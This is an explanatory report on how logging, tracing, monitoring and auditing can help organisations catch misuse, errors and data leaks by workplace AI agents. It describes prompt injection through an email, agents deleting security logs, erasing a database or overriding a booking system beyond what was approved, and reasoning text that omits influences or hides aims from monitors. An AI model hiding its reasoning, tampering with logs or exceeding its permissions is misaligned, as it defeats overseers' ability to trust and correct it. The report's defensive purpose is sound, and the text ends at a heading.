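# Using transparency to prevent misuse, errors and data leaks by AI agents at work

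## What an AI agent does at work and how seeing it could prevent harm

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using connected tools such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment system to act on other systems. Organisations use agents to answer customers, file expenses, write software and keep records. Transparency here means the extent to which the people responsible for an agent can see what it did, what data it used, whom it acted for and what resulted. Security agencies, researchers and AI companies expect transparency to help organisations catch misuse, limit the damage from mistakes and keep sensitive data from leaking. This expectation is reasonable, but it depends on several conditions, and an organisation can meet most of them and still fail to prevent any harm.

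### One run of an office agent

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts the plan until it finishes or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorizes the expense and enters it in the company's expense system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and the agent reads the policy, changes its plan and carries on.

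A run is everything from the instruction to the last action. A tool call is a request the agent makes to another system during a run, such as opening a file or submitting a form. The employee in this case typed a sentence and answered one question, and probably saw little of what happened in between. In usage data that Anthropic collected from its coding agent, Claude Code, each instruction from a user set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

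An agent has only the access that somebody gives it. Often it acts through an employee's account, but sometimes it has its own, which may have more access than the employee's. In both cases, the expense system accepts a request if the account may file expenses, without checking whether the employee wanted that request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes what can follow as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with few permissions gets an agent with many to do something that the person could not do directly.

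*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient reports that the email contained information the company should not have shared. The company wants to know what happened, whether the agent followed policy, and who or what was responsible. According to Nian and colleagues, nobody could answer these questions with confidence in most organisations that run agents today. Their evidence comes only from open-source projects, so for commercial products this is a judgement.

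### Misuse, error and data leak

Misuse occurs when an employee, or an outsider who has gained influence over an agent, uses it for a purpose its organisation does not allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example in which an employee outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to delete security logs along with its routine work. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee has no authority to order the deletion.

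An outsider can influence an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can fail to distinguish them. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The company trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and pays outside testers to attempt them, but it does not guarantee protection.

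An error is a harmful action that nobody intended, taken by an agent trying to do its task. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a news report about an assistant that was booking gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

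A data leak occurs when misuse or error exposes sensitive information to a person or system not entitled to it. This can happen without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that exposed live passwords while looking for a missing file.

One event can involve misuse, an error and a leak, because a leak is a result and the other two are ways it can happen. Suppose the customer in the email case had earlier sent the company a message with a hidden instruction asking for a rival's contact details. The agent follows the instruction, which is misuse by an outsider. While collecting the details, it copies the wrong range of rows and includes forty other customers, which is an error because even the outsider didn't want them. All of this information then leaves the company, which is a leak. An investigator has to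 check where the instruction came from to identify the misuse, compare the instruction with the agent's steps to identify the error, and check the message's content and destination to identify the leak. A record good enough to establish one of these may not help with the others.

### Logs, traces and audits

A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events. In the email case, the database probably has a log of the query and the mail server a log of the message, but neither shows that the two belong to the same task. A trace links the log entries from one run in order, showing which step led to which. Nian and colleagues also describe a version of their example in which the agent first tried to send another email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. The entries for the query and the sent message would look the same if none of this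 had happened. A reviewer needs to see the blocked attempt, the retry and the approval to judge whether the agent corrected itself or got around a rule.

Monitoring means that a person or machine reads logs or live activity to raise an alarm or stop an action. It does not require anyone to keep a log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately whether or not the app stores the chat. A company can also store everything and read none of it, and this is probably common.

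Nian and colleagues define three related terms. Auditing means reconstructing what an agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability is a property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit and gives the auditor access to it. Accountability is the goal, a state in which somebody can determine whether the agent complied and who answers for it if it did not. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. In the email case, auditing starts when the complaint arrives, but auditability depended on how the company set the agent up months earlier, because evidence that was not captured at the time cannot be added later.

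### Where the expectation comes from

Companies kept records of what their staff and software did long before AI agents existed. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, from December 2023, was an early paper to apply this idea to agents. It argued that the more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they can notice problems and step in, during the run or after it. OpenAI suggested giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the work less than asking them to approve each step. Since users would often lack the time to read the ledger, OpenAI also suggested that a second AI system could review the first.

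A month later Chan and colleagues gave the idea a name and a structure. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assessed three kinds of measure for providing it:

- Agent identifiers indicate that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. In the email case, the message could have carried a mark telling the recipient or the mail service that an agent sent it.
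- Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so that someone can intervene. It might have flagged the draft.
- Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later trace a harm to its cause.

This kind of monitoring catches only problems that the monitor can recognise immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore thought it best suited to breaches of clear rules, such as leaks of sensitive information. They expected logs to reveal new kinds of problems that monitors could learn to look for. They wrote mainly about AI companies that run agents for the public, and about the regulators who might oversee them. They presented the measures as options for study. Their main worry was privacy, because once agents do much of what people do, information about an agent is close to being information about its user.

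This vocabulary has since appeared in official guidance. An international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a list of ten principles for managing agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to set up monitoring that gives them visibility throughout a task. It said this may include live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a means of halting the agent. Without a means of halting the agent, the other measures can only provide information.

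### From record to prevention

For transparency to stop a harm, five things have to hold in turn:

1. Something records the action, or at least observes it as it happens.
2. The record is true.
3. A person or a program reads it.
4. The reading happens in time.
5. The reader has the power to act.

Even extensive logs can miss some of what an agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that tools may operate outside the monitoring system's boundary, and that an agent can start other agents its operators do not see. Log entries can also lack the details needed to trace a leak. If an entry records only that the agent queried the customer database, without the query or the data that came back, the company could not use it to determine whose details ended up in the email.

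Complete and accurate logs can still mislead the people who read them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an intruder takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs correctly list the trusted agent's account at every step, so the activity looks legitimate and reviewers take longer to detect that an intruder is in control.

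Someone then has to read the agent logs. They are long, and the agencies describe much of their content as repetitive or loosely structured. If one instruction can lead to a hundred actions, a manager with a team of twenty will not read every entry, so nearly every proposal since 2023 relies on software for most of the reading.

Time is the hardest condition to meet when an action cannot be undone. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports on an agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone reading a log to intervene. The customer email leaves about as little time between the finished draft and its delivery. To stop actions like these, an organisation needs a pre-execution check, which tests a tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Reading the trace later still has some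 value. If the agent writes to hundreds of customers, someone who reads the trace the next morning can identify the other recipients of the same mistake, and the company can halt the next batch.

The power to act depends partly on technical controls and partly on a person's authority. Chan and colleagues have in mind something like a bank, which watches transactions and suspends an account when it suspects fraud. An analyst who sees the draft email on a dashboard but can only open a ticket with another department cannot suspend the agent in this way.

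If any link breaks, the harm still happens, and if the first one breaks, the company also has no usable record. Nian and colleagues consider how different measures would have affected the customer email. Inspecting the agent's code before launch could have revealed that the email-sending step kept no proper log. A pre-execution check would have intercepted the message, compared it with the data-handling policy, asked for human approval if the company required it, and kept a signed record of the outcome. Reconstructing the events could have established who was responsible, but only after the email had reached the recipient's inbox.

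This is a thought experiment, and its middle part is more hopeful than the rest of the paper supports. The checks that Nian and colleagues formalise can handle rules about structure, such as a rule that no message may leave the company after the agent has read a certain class of data unless that data has been cleaned first. They concede that their framework cannot decide rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. A check would therefore have caught the email only if the company had managed to turn its policy into a rule about structure.

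### Deterrence

Records can also prevent harm before anyone reads them, by discouraging people from causing it. OpenAI argued that when nobody can block a harmful use, it may still be possible to deter it by making it likely that the use will be traced back to the user.

The best evidence that visibility prevents harm comes from people working without agents. *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013) found that people said they were substantially less inclined to break access rules when a system made them identifiable and aware of logging and audits. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) measured actual behaviour. Over seven months in 2018, the monitoring system of a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patient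 records without permission. The same night, 219 of them received an email stating that the centre had identified them and that such access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. Four people in the first group (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 in the second (40%).

The system had recorded and flagged both groups alike, so the group that received no email shows what happens when nobody acts on a record. The size of the effect should be treated with some caution because the study covered a single institution, the email combined a warning with a reminder of the rule, and one of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access. Still, the gap between 2% and 40% is wide enough that a substantial effect could remain after allowing for these limitations.

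Deterrence works only on people who know they can be identified. It does not prevent errors, such as an agent misreading a customer table, because the agent is not weighing the risk of discovery. It is also unlikely to stop people who write prompt injections, since they are usually strangers with good reason to expect that their names won't appear in any log. Deterrence is therefore mainly useful with employees, but an employee who acts through an agent may assume that the log will show the agent's name instead of their own, and they will be right if the agent works under a shared account.

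## Choosing what to record and tying each action to a person

An organisation can record only the agents it knows about, so the first step is to take an inventory. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each agent's identity to an approved role, and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. They also advise refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry.

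### Finding the agents

Making the comparison is harder than building the registry. A list built from approval requests contains only the agents that somebody asked permission for. Without asking anyone, a salesperson can connect an assistant to a work mailbox in minutes, a developer can run a coding agent on a laptop, and a manager can switch on an agent feature in software the company already pays for.

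These agents leave signs elsewhere. An agent that reads a mailbox from a vendor's servers usually needs the employee's permission to connect, and the mail system keeps a list of these permissions. An agent on a laptop should appear in the inventory of installed software, and it connects over the network to the company that supplies its model. Expense claims may show a subscription. No single search finds every agent. For example, office network logs don't show an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers.

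Some suppliers now compile part of the list automatically. In 2025 Microsoft launched Entra Agent ID, a single directory of the agents that customers build with its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry tools. It planned to add agents from its other products and from outside suppliers. A directory like this saves a lot of work, but it leaves out any agent that runs on a laptop under an employee's own password, because that agent has no identity of its own.

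Each entry in the registry needs to name an owner, a person who is responsible for the agent and can switch it off. The entry should also list the agent's purpose, who may instruct it, which systems it may access and where its logs are kept. When the owner leaves the company, someone has to take over the agent or shut it down, because otherwise an alert about it will eventually go to a mailbox nobody reads.

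### Shared accounts and borrowed tokens

Refusing access to unregistered agents works only if every agent signs in as itself. Many do not.

Suppose six agents and two administrators all use the same account, "reporting", to query the customer database, so the database log lists every query under that name. An investigator can narrow the search by time, but if two agents ran queries in the same minute, the investigator can't tell from the log which agent ran which query. The company also can't cut off one agent without cutting off the other five. The agencies also warn that keys are easier to steal when several agents share them or when they never change, and that a thief then works under a trusted name.

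Letting an agent use an employee's token causes the opposite mistake. A token is a digital pass that a system issues when someone signs in, and any software holding it can act as that person. If the agent in the customer-email case uses the employee's token, the mail server records that the employee sent the message, even if the employee asked only for a draft and never saw the final text. An employee who did misuse the agent can also blame it, and the mail server's log doesn't show whether that is true.

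The remedy is to record both the agent and the employee it acts for. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The mail server can then record that agent A-117 sent the message on behalf of employee 2093. Recording both also restores the deterrent effect that a shared account weakens.

### Following a task from one agent to another

Two names are enough when one agent does the whole job, but agents also pass work to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in such cases as a chain from the user to the agent, then to a skill (packaged instructions or code that an agent can load), a tool and finally an outside service. A person who approves a step may also belong in the chain.

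In one of their examples, agent A gives a task to agent B. Agent B loads a third-party skill, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that B chose the skill during the run. An investigator works back from the last link towards the person and can't trace anything beyond the first missing link. B looks responsible because it is the only party in the record.

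To avoid this, every log entry can include the run number, the number of the step that led to it and the identity of the person who started the run. When one agent hands work to another, the log also needs to include the permissions passed on with it and when they expire. The agencies advise against letting agents delegate without approval unless there is such a record and the permissions have an expiry time.

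Even tools built for this purpose fall short. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a system some of them developed to check tool calls, records which agent made a call and the session it belonged to, but only part of the chain behind it. They list recording the full chain as an open problem because agent frameworks use different formats for their events.

A single chain of delegation may also be too simple to explain an action. The agencies describe a hypothetical wrong payment that results from small decisions by a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent, each with its own fragment of the log. To explain the payment, an investigator has to know which agent's output influenced which other agent. Shared memory raises a similar difficulty. Nian and colleagues cite research in which an agent serving several users applied material from one user's work to another's, without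 any attacker. A log entry should therefore identify the origin of any stored material the agent used, as well as the person it was working for at the time.

### Microsoft's sign-in logs as an example

Microsoft has adapted the logs of Entra ID, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins, to include agents. Each kind of agent has a template, called a blueprint, and each running agent has its own agent identity. An agent may also have a user account that lets it act as a user.

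The audit log records each of these under an older category. Creating a blueprint appears as "Add application", creating an agent identity as "Add service principal" (a service principal is an account for software), and creating an agent's user account as "Add user". An administrator who reads only these labels could mistake a new agent for a new employee. To tell them apart, the administrator can check the agentType field, which contains "notAgentic" for ordinary people and programs. Any other value means that an agent was involved. The blueprintId field links each agent to its blueprint, so if a blueprint is faulty, the administrator can find every agent made from it.

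Sign-ins are more scattered, because an agent can use permissions that a user has delegated to it or permissions of its own. Its sign-ins may therefore fall into any of four logs: interactive user sign-ins, non-interactive user sign-ins, service principals and managed identities. According to Microsoft's documentation, the classic view shows only interactive user sign-ins. An administrator who relies on it will miss agents that sign in any other way. The newer logs have an "Is Agent" filter that searches across the categories.

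A program that fetches audit entries through Microsoft's interface receives two of the agentType values only if it includes a special request header. One of these values marks agents' user accounts, so a company that copies its logs to another system with an older script could lose this label without noticing.

Microsoft says it added agents to the sign-in logs partly because administrators kept asking which resources their agents were accessing. The logs record those resources, but not the text of an email or the rows a database returned. When an agent signs in with its own permissions, the sign-in alone also does not identify the employee who gave the instruction. For those details, the company needs a record of the agent's run.

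### Events worth recording

Nian and colleagues record only actions that matter under some policy, such as tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegation. For each action, they want the record to include its type, input, output, time and context. Nobody needs to store every internal calculation of the model. For office agents, the record would cover roughly the following items.

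| Event | What to keep | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request, who made it and when | Whether the employee asked for the action |
| Material read | The document, message or record, its version and its origin | Where a hidden instruction or a wrong figure came in |
| Tool call | The tool, the full arguments and the result | What the agent did, and to which data |
| Permission decision | The rule and the outcome: allow, block or hold | Whether the checks worked, including on actions that never took effect |
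| Approval | Who approved, when, and exactly which version | Whether a person agreed to this action or to an earlier draft |
| Retry | The earlier attempt, why it failed and what changed | Whether the agent corrected a mistake or got round a rule |
| Hand-over | The two agents, the task and the permissions passed on | Who started the work |
| Model version | The model, the agent software and their settings | Why the same request had a different result last week |

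The last row is easy to neglect because nothing seems to happen when a supplier updates a model. The agencies point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, by chance or because the surrounding material differs. An investigator who does not know the model version cannot tell whether an update caused the difference instead.

A missing log entry is ambiguous. If a run has no approval entry, nobody may have approved the action, or the system may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, though they regard the general problem as unsolved. An easy partial measure is to write "approval not required" or "approval refused" where it applies, so that a blank always means the recording failed.

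### Operations, reasoning and context

A trace contains three kinds of information: operations, context and reasoning. Operations are what the agent did to other systems. Context is the input the model received, including the instruction, documents, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. Reasoning is the text many models write while working out what to do next.

Operations are the strongest evidence because another system can often confirm them. If the agent's log shows a sent email, the mail server should have it too. Context is nearly as useful and often reveals more. If an agent emailed a rival's contact details to a customer, the operations would show only that it sent them, while the context would include the earlier message asking for them. Context still leaves some guesswork because a trace usually shows what information the model had, but not which parts it relied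 on.

Reasoning text can be an incomplete explanation of what a model did, though an investigator will be tempted to read it first. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. They selected cases where the hint had changed a model's answer, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones, but the experiment shows that a model's reasoning can read fluently and still omit something the model acted on.

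A model's written reasoning is more useful for monitoring when the model needs it to do the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had trouble hiding a harmful aim from a monitor when a task was too hard to complete without written intermediate steps, although models given substantial help could sometimes hide it. Looking up a customer and sending a short email is easy for a current model, so the reasoning in that run could leave out a great deal.

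The agencies' 2026 guidance sensibly recommends monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, even though it warns that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. It also recommends flagging differences between what an agent states it intends to do and what it does. Suppose the reasoning contains "I have removed the other customers' details", but the attachment lists forty of them. The statement is false, but it indicates that the agent had recognised the need to remove the details, which points towards a failed edit. An investigator who saw only the reasoning would have been wrongly reassured. Investigators can therefore use reasoning to find leads, but should not use it to settle whether the agent complied with a rule.

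### The customer email as a log entry

Here is what the entry for the customer email might contain if a policy check blocked the first attempt. The names and numbers are invented.

```
Time            2 December 2026, 14:07:31 UTC
Run and step    R-4471, step 9 (follows step 8)
Requested by    employee 2093, sales
Carried out by  agent A-117 "customer-mail", version 3.2
Agent's owner   employee 1406, head of customer service
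Model           provider, model name and exact version
Action          send email
Recipient       one address outside the company
Content         draft 2, stored separately as item C-90215
Data used       customer database, query at step 3, 41 rows
Policy check    rule 12, customer data leaving the company: hold
Approval        employee 1780, 14:07:12, for draft 2
Attempt         2; check blocked attempt 1 at step 6
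Result          mail server accepted message M-55812
```

An email about one customer should not have drawn on 41 records. Someone reading the entry the next morning could see this from the number of rows, without opening the message. They could then check the stored content to find out whether the final draft included the other 40 customers' details.

The approval line identifies the draft as well as the person. If it contained only "approved", the agent could change the text afterwards and the entry would look the same. The message number in the last line lets an investigator find the same email in the mail server's log, even if that log doesn't record runs or agents. Because the text is kept in a separate store, most reviewers can work from the entry without reading customers' data (see "Protecting privacy in the records").

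### What happens when one field is missing

A log can contain millions of entries and still be useless for checking a particular rule. Nian and colleagues give a short proof of this, but only for rules about structure, the kind that a program can check.

Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the log entries for the steps that could bear on it together contain every field the rule needs. If a required field is missing from all of those entries, the program must return "undecidable" instead of "comply" or "violate".

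A company might require a person to approve any email containing customer data before it leaves the company. To check this rule, a program needs to know the recipient, the kind of data, whether someone approved the email, and when it was approved and sent. From the entry above, the program can confirm that employee 1780 approved draft 2 nineteen seconds before the agent sent it, so the email complied.

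Deleting the approval line loses nothing if step 8 has its own entry for the approval, because the program can find the information there. But if the company designed its log without a field for approvals, the entry for step 8 has nowhere to record who agreed. The program can detect that an email with customer data went to an outside address, but it cannot determine whether anyone approved it, and more entries in the same format would not help.

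The same gap affects every other rule that depends on approval, which might include rules for payments above a limit, deletion of records or changes to a supplier's bank details. A blank field doesn't show whether anyone approved the action, so reviewers will accuse people who followed the rules if they treat it as a violation, or miss real violations if they treat it as compliance. Adding the field later fixes only future runs. For past runs, the company would have to hope to find a record of the approval somewhere else, such as in a chat message.

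Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, and it does follow almost directly from their definition. The definition is also slightly too strict. The rule covers only outside recipients, so an email to a colleague inside the company complies whatever the approval field contains. A missing approval field makes it impossible to judge compliance only when the recipient is outside the company. Those are the cases the company wrote the rule for, so the practical lesson still holds. Before the agent starts work, a company should write down its rules, then list the fields each one needs and check that the log has a place for all of them.

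### Where to capture the events

No single recording point captures all of these fields. A company can record activity inside the agent software, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system or network, or in the system the agent acts on.

Recording inside the agent software gives the fullest account of a run, because the software has the instruction, the context, the reasoning and the failed attempts, and can link them as they occur. But somebody has to add recording to each kind of agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops shared formats and tools for recording what software does, describes this work in *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). Engineers find suitable places in the framework to attach the recording, translate the framework's operations into common terms, test the output and keep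 the recording working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry says this takes substantial time for every new framework. It has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

Suppliers are starting to provide this recording themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its agents directly to the monitoring tools they already use. This helps a company monitor the agents it has set up, but not an agent that an employee installed and never connected to the company's logs. An agent under an attacker's control may also produce a false record of its actions.

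A gateway handles tool calls on their way from the agent to other systems. Aegis works in roughly this position, and Nian and colleagues report that it records each call's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It distinguishes allowed, blocked and held calls, so an attempt that never reached the mail server still leaves an entry. A gateway can also stop a call, because the call has to pass through it. But it records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses anything the agent sends to the mail server by another route and any further actions a tool starts on its own. It may also lack the employee's original instruction unless the agent software passes that along.

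Recording in the operating system or network requires less cooperation from the agent. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that captures traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Recording at this level can reveal undocumented connections between services. It can also help with the inventory, since an unregistered agent still opens files and makes connections. But it mostly captures activity without its purpose. An investigator might see that a process contacted the mail server at 14:07 and not know which employee's request led to it. Encryption may also hide the content, and this method cannot record an agent on a supplier's machines.

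The system an agent acts on holds the best evidence of what finally took effect. The mail server can record whether it accepted a message, and the database can record whether rows changed, even if the agent bypassed the gateway. But the mail server has no entry for a draft that a check blocked earlier, and it can identify the employee only if it receives that identity from elsewhere. Many systems also record changes more carefully than reads, which is a problem when the harm is a data leak.

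For the customer email, an organization could reasonably record the run inside the agent software, check and record the sending at a gateway, and keep the mail server's log for comparison. The agencies recommend this kind of overlap, with independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. If the agent reported one email and the server logged two, either the recording is incomplete or somebody else is using the agent's account. "Keeping the record complete and unaltered" covers how to protect these records from alteration.

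### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Records from several sources are hard to combine if each source names the same field differently. One framework may call a field "model" and another "engine", so a search for one name will miss the other. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* offers a common vocabulary. A span is a record of one operation from start to end, and the linked spans of a run form its trace.

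The April 2026 text has standard names for operations such as calling a model, creating or invoking an agent, running a workflow, retrieving material and executing a tool. It also has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested, the model that responded, the conversation, the source of any data and the type of any error. A company could use these to fill in much of the customer-email entry.

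The standard operations do not include an approval or a permission decision, and the fields for calling a remote agent do not include the person the agent is acting for. A company may add its own operations and fields, but other companies' tools will not automatically recognize them. If it uses only the standard list, it will have the problem Nian and colleagues describe, with plenty of entries but no way to check any rule about approval.

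OpenTelemetry leaves the model's input, output and standing instructions out of its records by default, and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. It also recommends leaving out the full definitions of the agent's tools by default, because they can be large. These defaults are reasonable for engineers who want to know why a service is slow. But an investigator looking for a leak needs to know what left the company, so somebody has to decide in advance which content to keep.

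The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, found new material on AI agents or models in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's supplier, "gen_ai.system", with "gen_ai.provider.name". Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Version 1.41 added workflows and separated calls to remote agents from calls within the same software. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June so that it could develop at its own pace, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August.

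Fngi (2026) notes in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents, that the conventions still had "Development" status in October. Fngi warns that when an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name may lose some of its data without showing an error. The transition rules make a mix of old and new names likely, because OpenTelemetry asks existing software that uses version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep producing the old names by default until its users choose the new ones. Two agents in the same company can therefore both follow the conventions and label the same fact differently.

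Fngi's remedy is to treat field names as a contract with a version number, convert them to one form when exporting the data, and check regularly that the dashboard covers what it should. The conventions are a good base for a company starting now because suppliers increasingly support them. The company should keep its own fields for people, permissions and approvals, and expect to rename some of the other fields.

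### How much data this produces

The quantities are easy to estimate. As an illustration, take a company with 500 agents, each of which carries out 20 runs a day with 40 events in a run:

500 × 20 × 40 = 400,000 events a day

At 2 KB an event, enough for the main facts and short arguments, the log grows by 0.8 GB a day, or about 290 GB a year. If the company keeps full content and the average event grows to 30 KB, the log grows by 12 GB a day, or about 4.4 TB a year. A company of that size can manage even the larger amount.

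If a person could judge each event in ten seconds, reviewing one day's log would take about 1,100 hours, or a full working day for some 140 people. The agencies say such logs are large because of long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context, and warn that the repetitive material makes useful signals harder to find.

Much of the repetition occurs because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If every step adds 1 KB and every event stores everything so far, the fortieth event contains 40 KB, and the 40-step run takes up 820 KB instead of 40 KB. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by number afterwards removes most of the repetition without losing evidence. Breaking the conversation into very small events doesn't solve the problem. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry moved away from recording each message as a separate event because long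 conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search and connect them.

Engineers who monitor a service's speed often keep only a sample of traces to save space. This is risky for investigating harm, because a discarded run may be the one that leaked the data. OpenTelemetry suggests having the operation, the model, its supplier, and the server's address and port available for sampling decisions. None of these fields shows whether a run accessed customer records or sent anything outside the company. A company that can't keep everything should record those facts too and use them to decide which runs to keep in full. It should still keep the short entries for every run.

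The agencies recommend storage methods that reduce volume without losing critical information, and they want tool results to be readable by people. The customer-email entry above fits on half a page, while the full content of the same run, at 30 KB an event, would come to 1.2 MB, or several hundred pages of text.

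## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

The log entry for the customer email shows that employee 1780 approved draft 2. An investigator who relies on this entry assumes that nobody changed it afterwards. Concluding that the agent never sent a second email because the log has no entry for one also assumes that the log is complete. Cryptography can expose a changed entry, but an organisation can find an event that never reached the log only by comparing the log with another source.

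### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign. An ordinary database table is at this level.
- Level 1, append-only: the storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry has a short code that depends on all the entries before it, so a change to one entry breaks the codes that follow.
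- Level 3, signed: the recorder also adds a digital signature to each entry or batch, which an outsider can check without relying on the company's own systems.

Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had protection that reveals tampering. Their tool, Aegis, reaches level 3, and its checks and signed records together delay a tool call by about 8 milliseconds.

The levels on the scale are different kinds of protection. Append-only storage prevents changes as long as its administrator is honest, while a hash chain only reveals changes after they are made. A company that can afford both should use both.

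### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the previous code:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its code, H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value.

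Suppose that in another version of the customer-email run, employee 1780 refused draft 2, the agent sent it anyway, and somebody later changed "refused" to "approved" in the log. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text the auditor finds | Stored code | Code the auditor calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database query returned 41 rows | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee 1780 approved draft 2 | b40a | e95d |
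| 3 | Agent sent draft 2 | 29f6 | 03bb |

The codes match for entry 1 but not for any later entry. The auditor can then recalculate the third code using the stored code b40a instead of e95d. This gives 29f6, so entry 3 is intact and the change affects only entry 2. The auditor can't turn b40a back into the original text, but can test a guess. If using "refused" in the entry produces b40a, that was the original word.

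This works only if the person who changed the entry left the codes alone. Anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate the second and third codes, and the chain will then look consistent. Removing entry 3 also leaves a consistent chain of two entries. The auditor can detect either change only with a copy of the old code, 29f6, from outside the log. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest code to a place that the log's administrators cannot change. Signatures help too, because a forger would need the signing key, but they add little if the key is on the same machine as the log.

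### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The software-update agent in the agencies' example could delete the security logs because the write access it needed to install patches also covered them. A hash chain might have shown that entries were missing but could not have restored them.

The log should therefore be kept where an agent can add entries but cannot read, edit or delete them. Blocking edits and deletions protects the evidence. Blocking reading is also necessary because the log may contain other employees' data, or hidden instructions from an earlier run that the agent could follow.

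The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs at all. A separate recorder, such as the gateway that handles tool calls, writes each entry instead. This is safer because the agent can't invent an entry for a call it never made. The agent software still has to send the recorder the employee's instruction and the documents the agent read. The recorder can add its own time and sequence number to this material and mark it as reported by the agent software.

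The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The system's permissions need to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misread an instruction to leave the logs alone. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) notes that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, documented attempts to falsify, edit or delete transcripts.

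### Agent Flight Recorder

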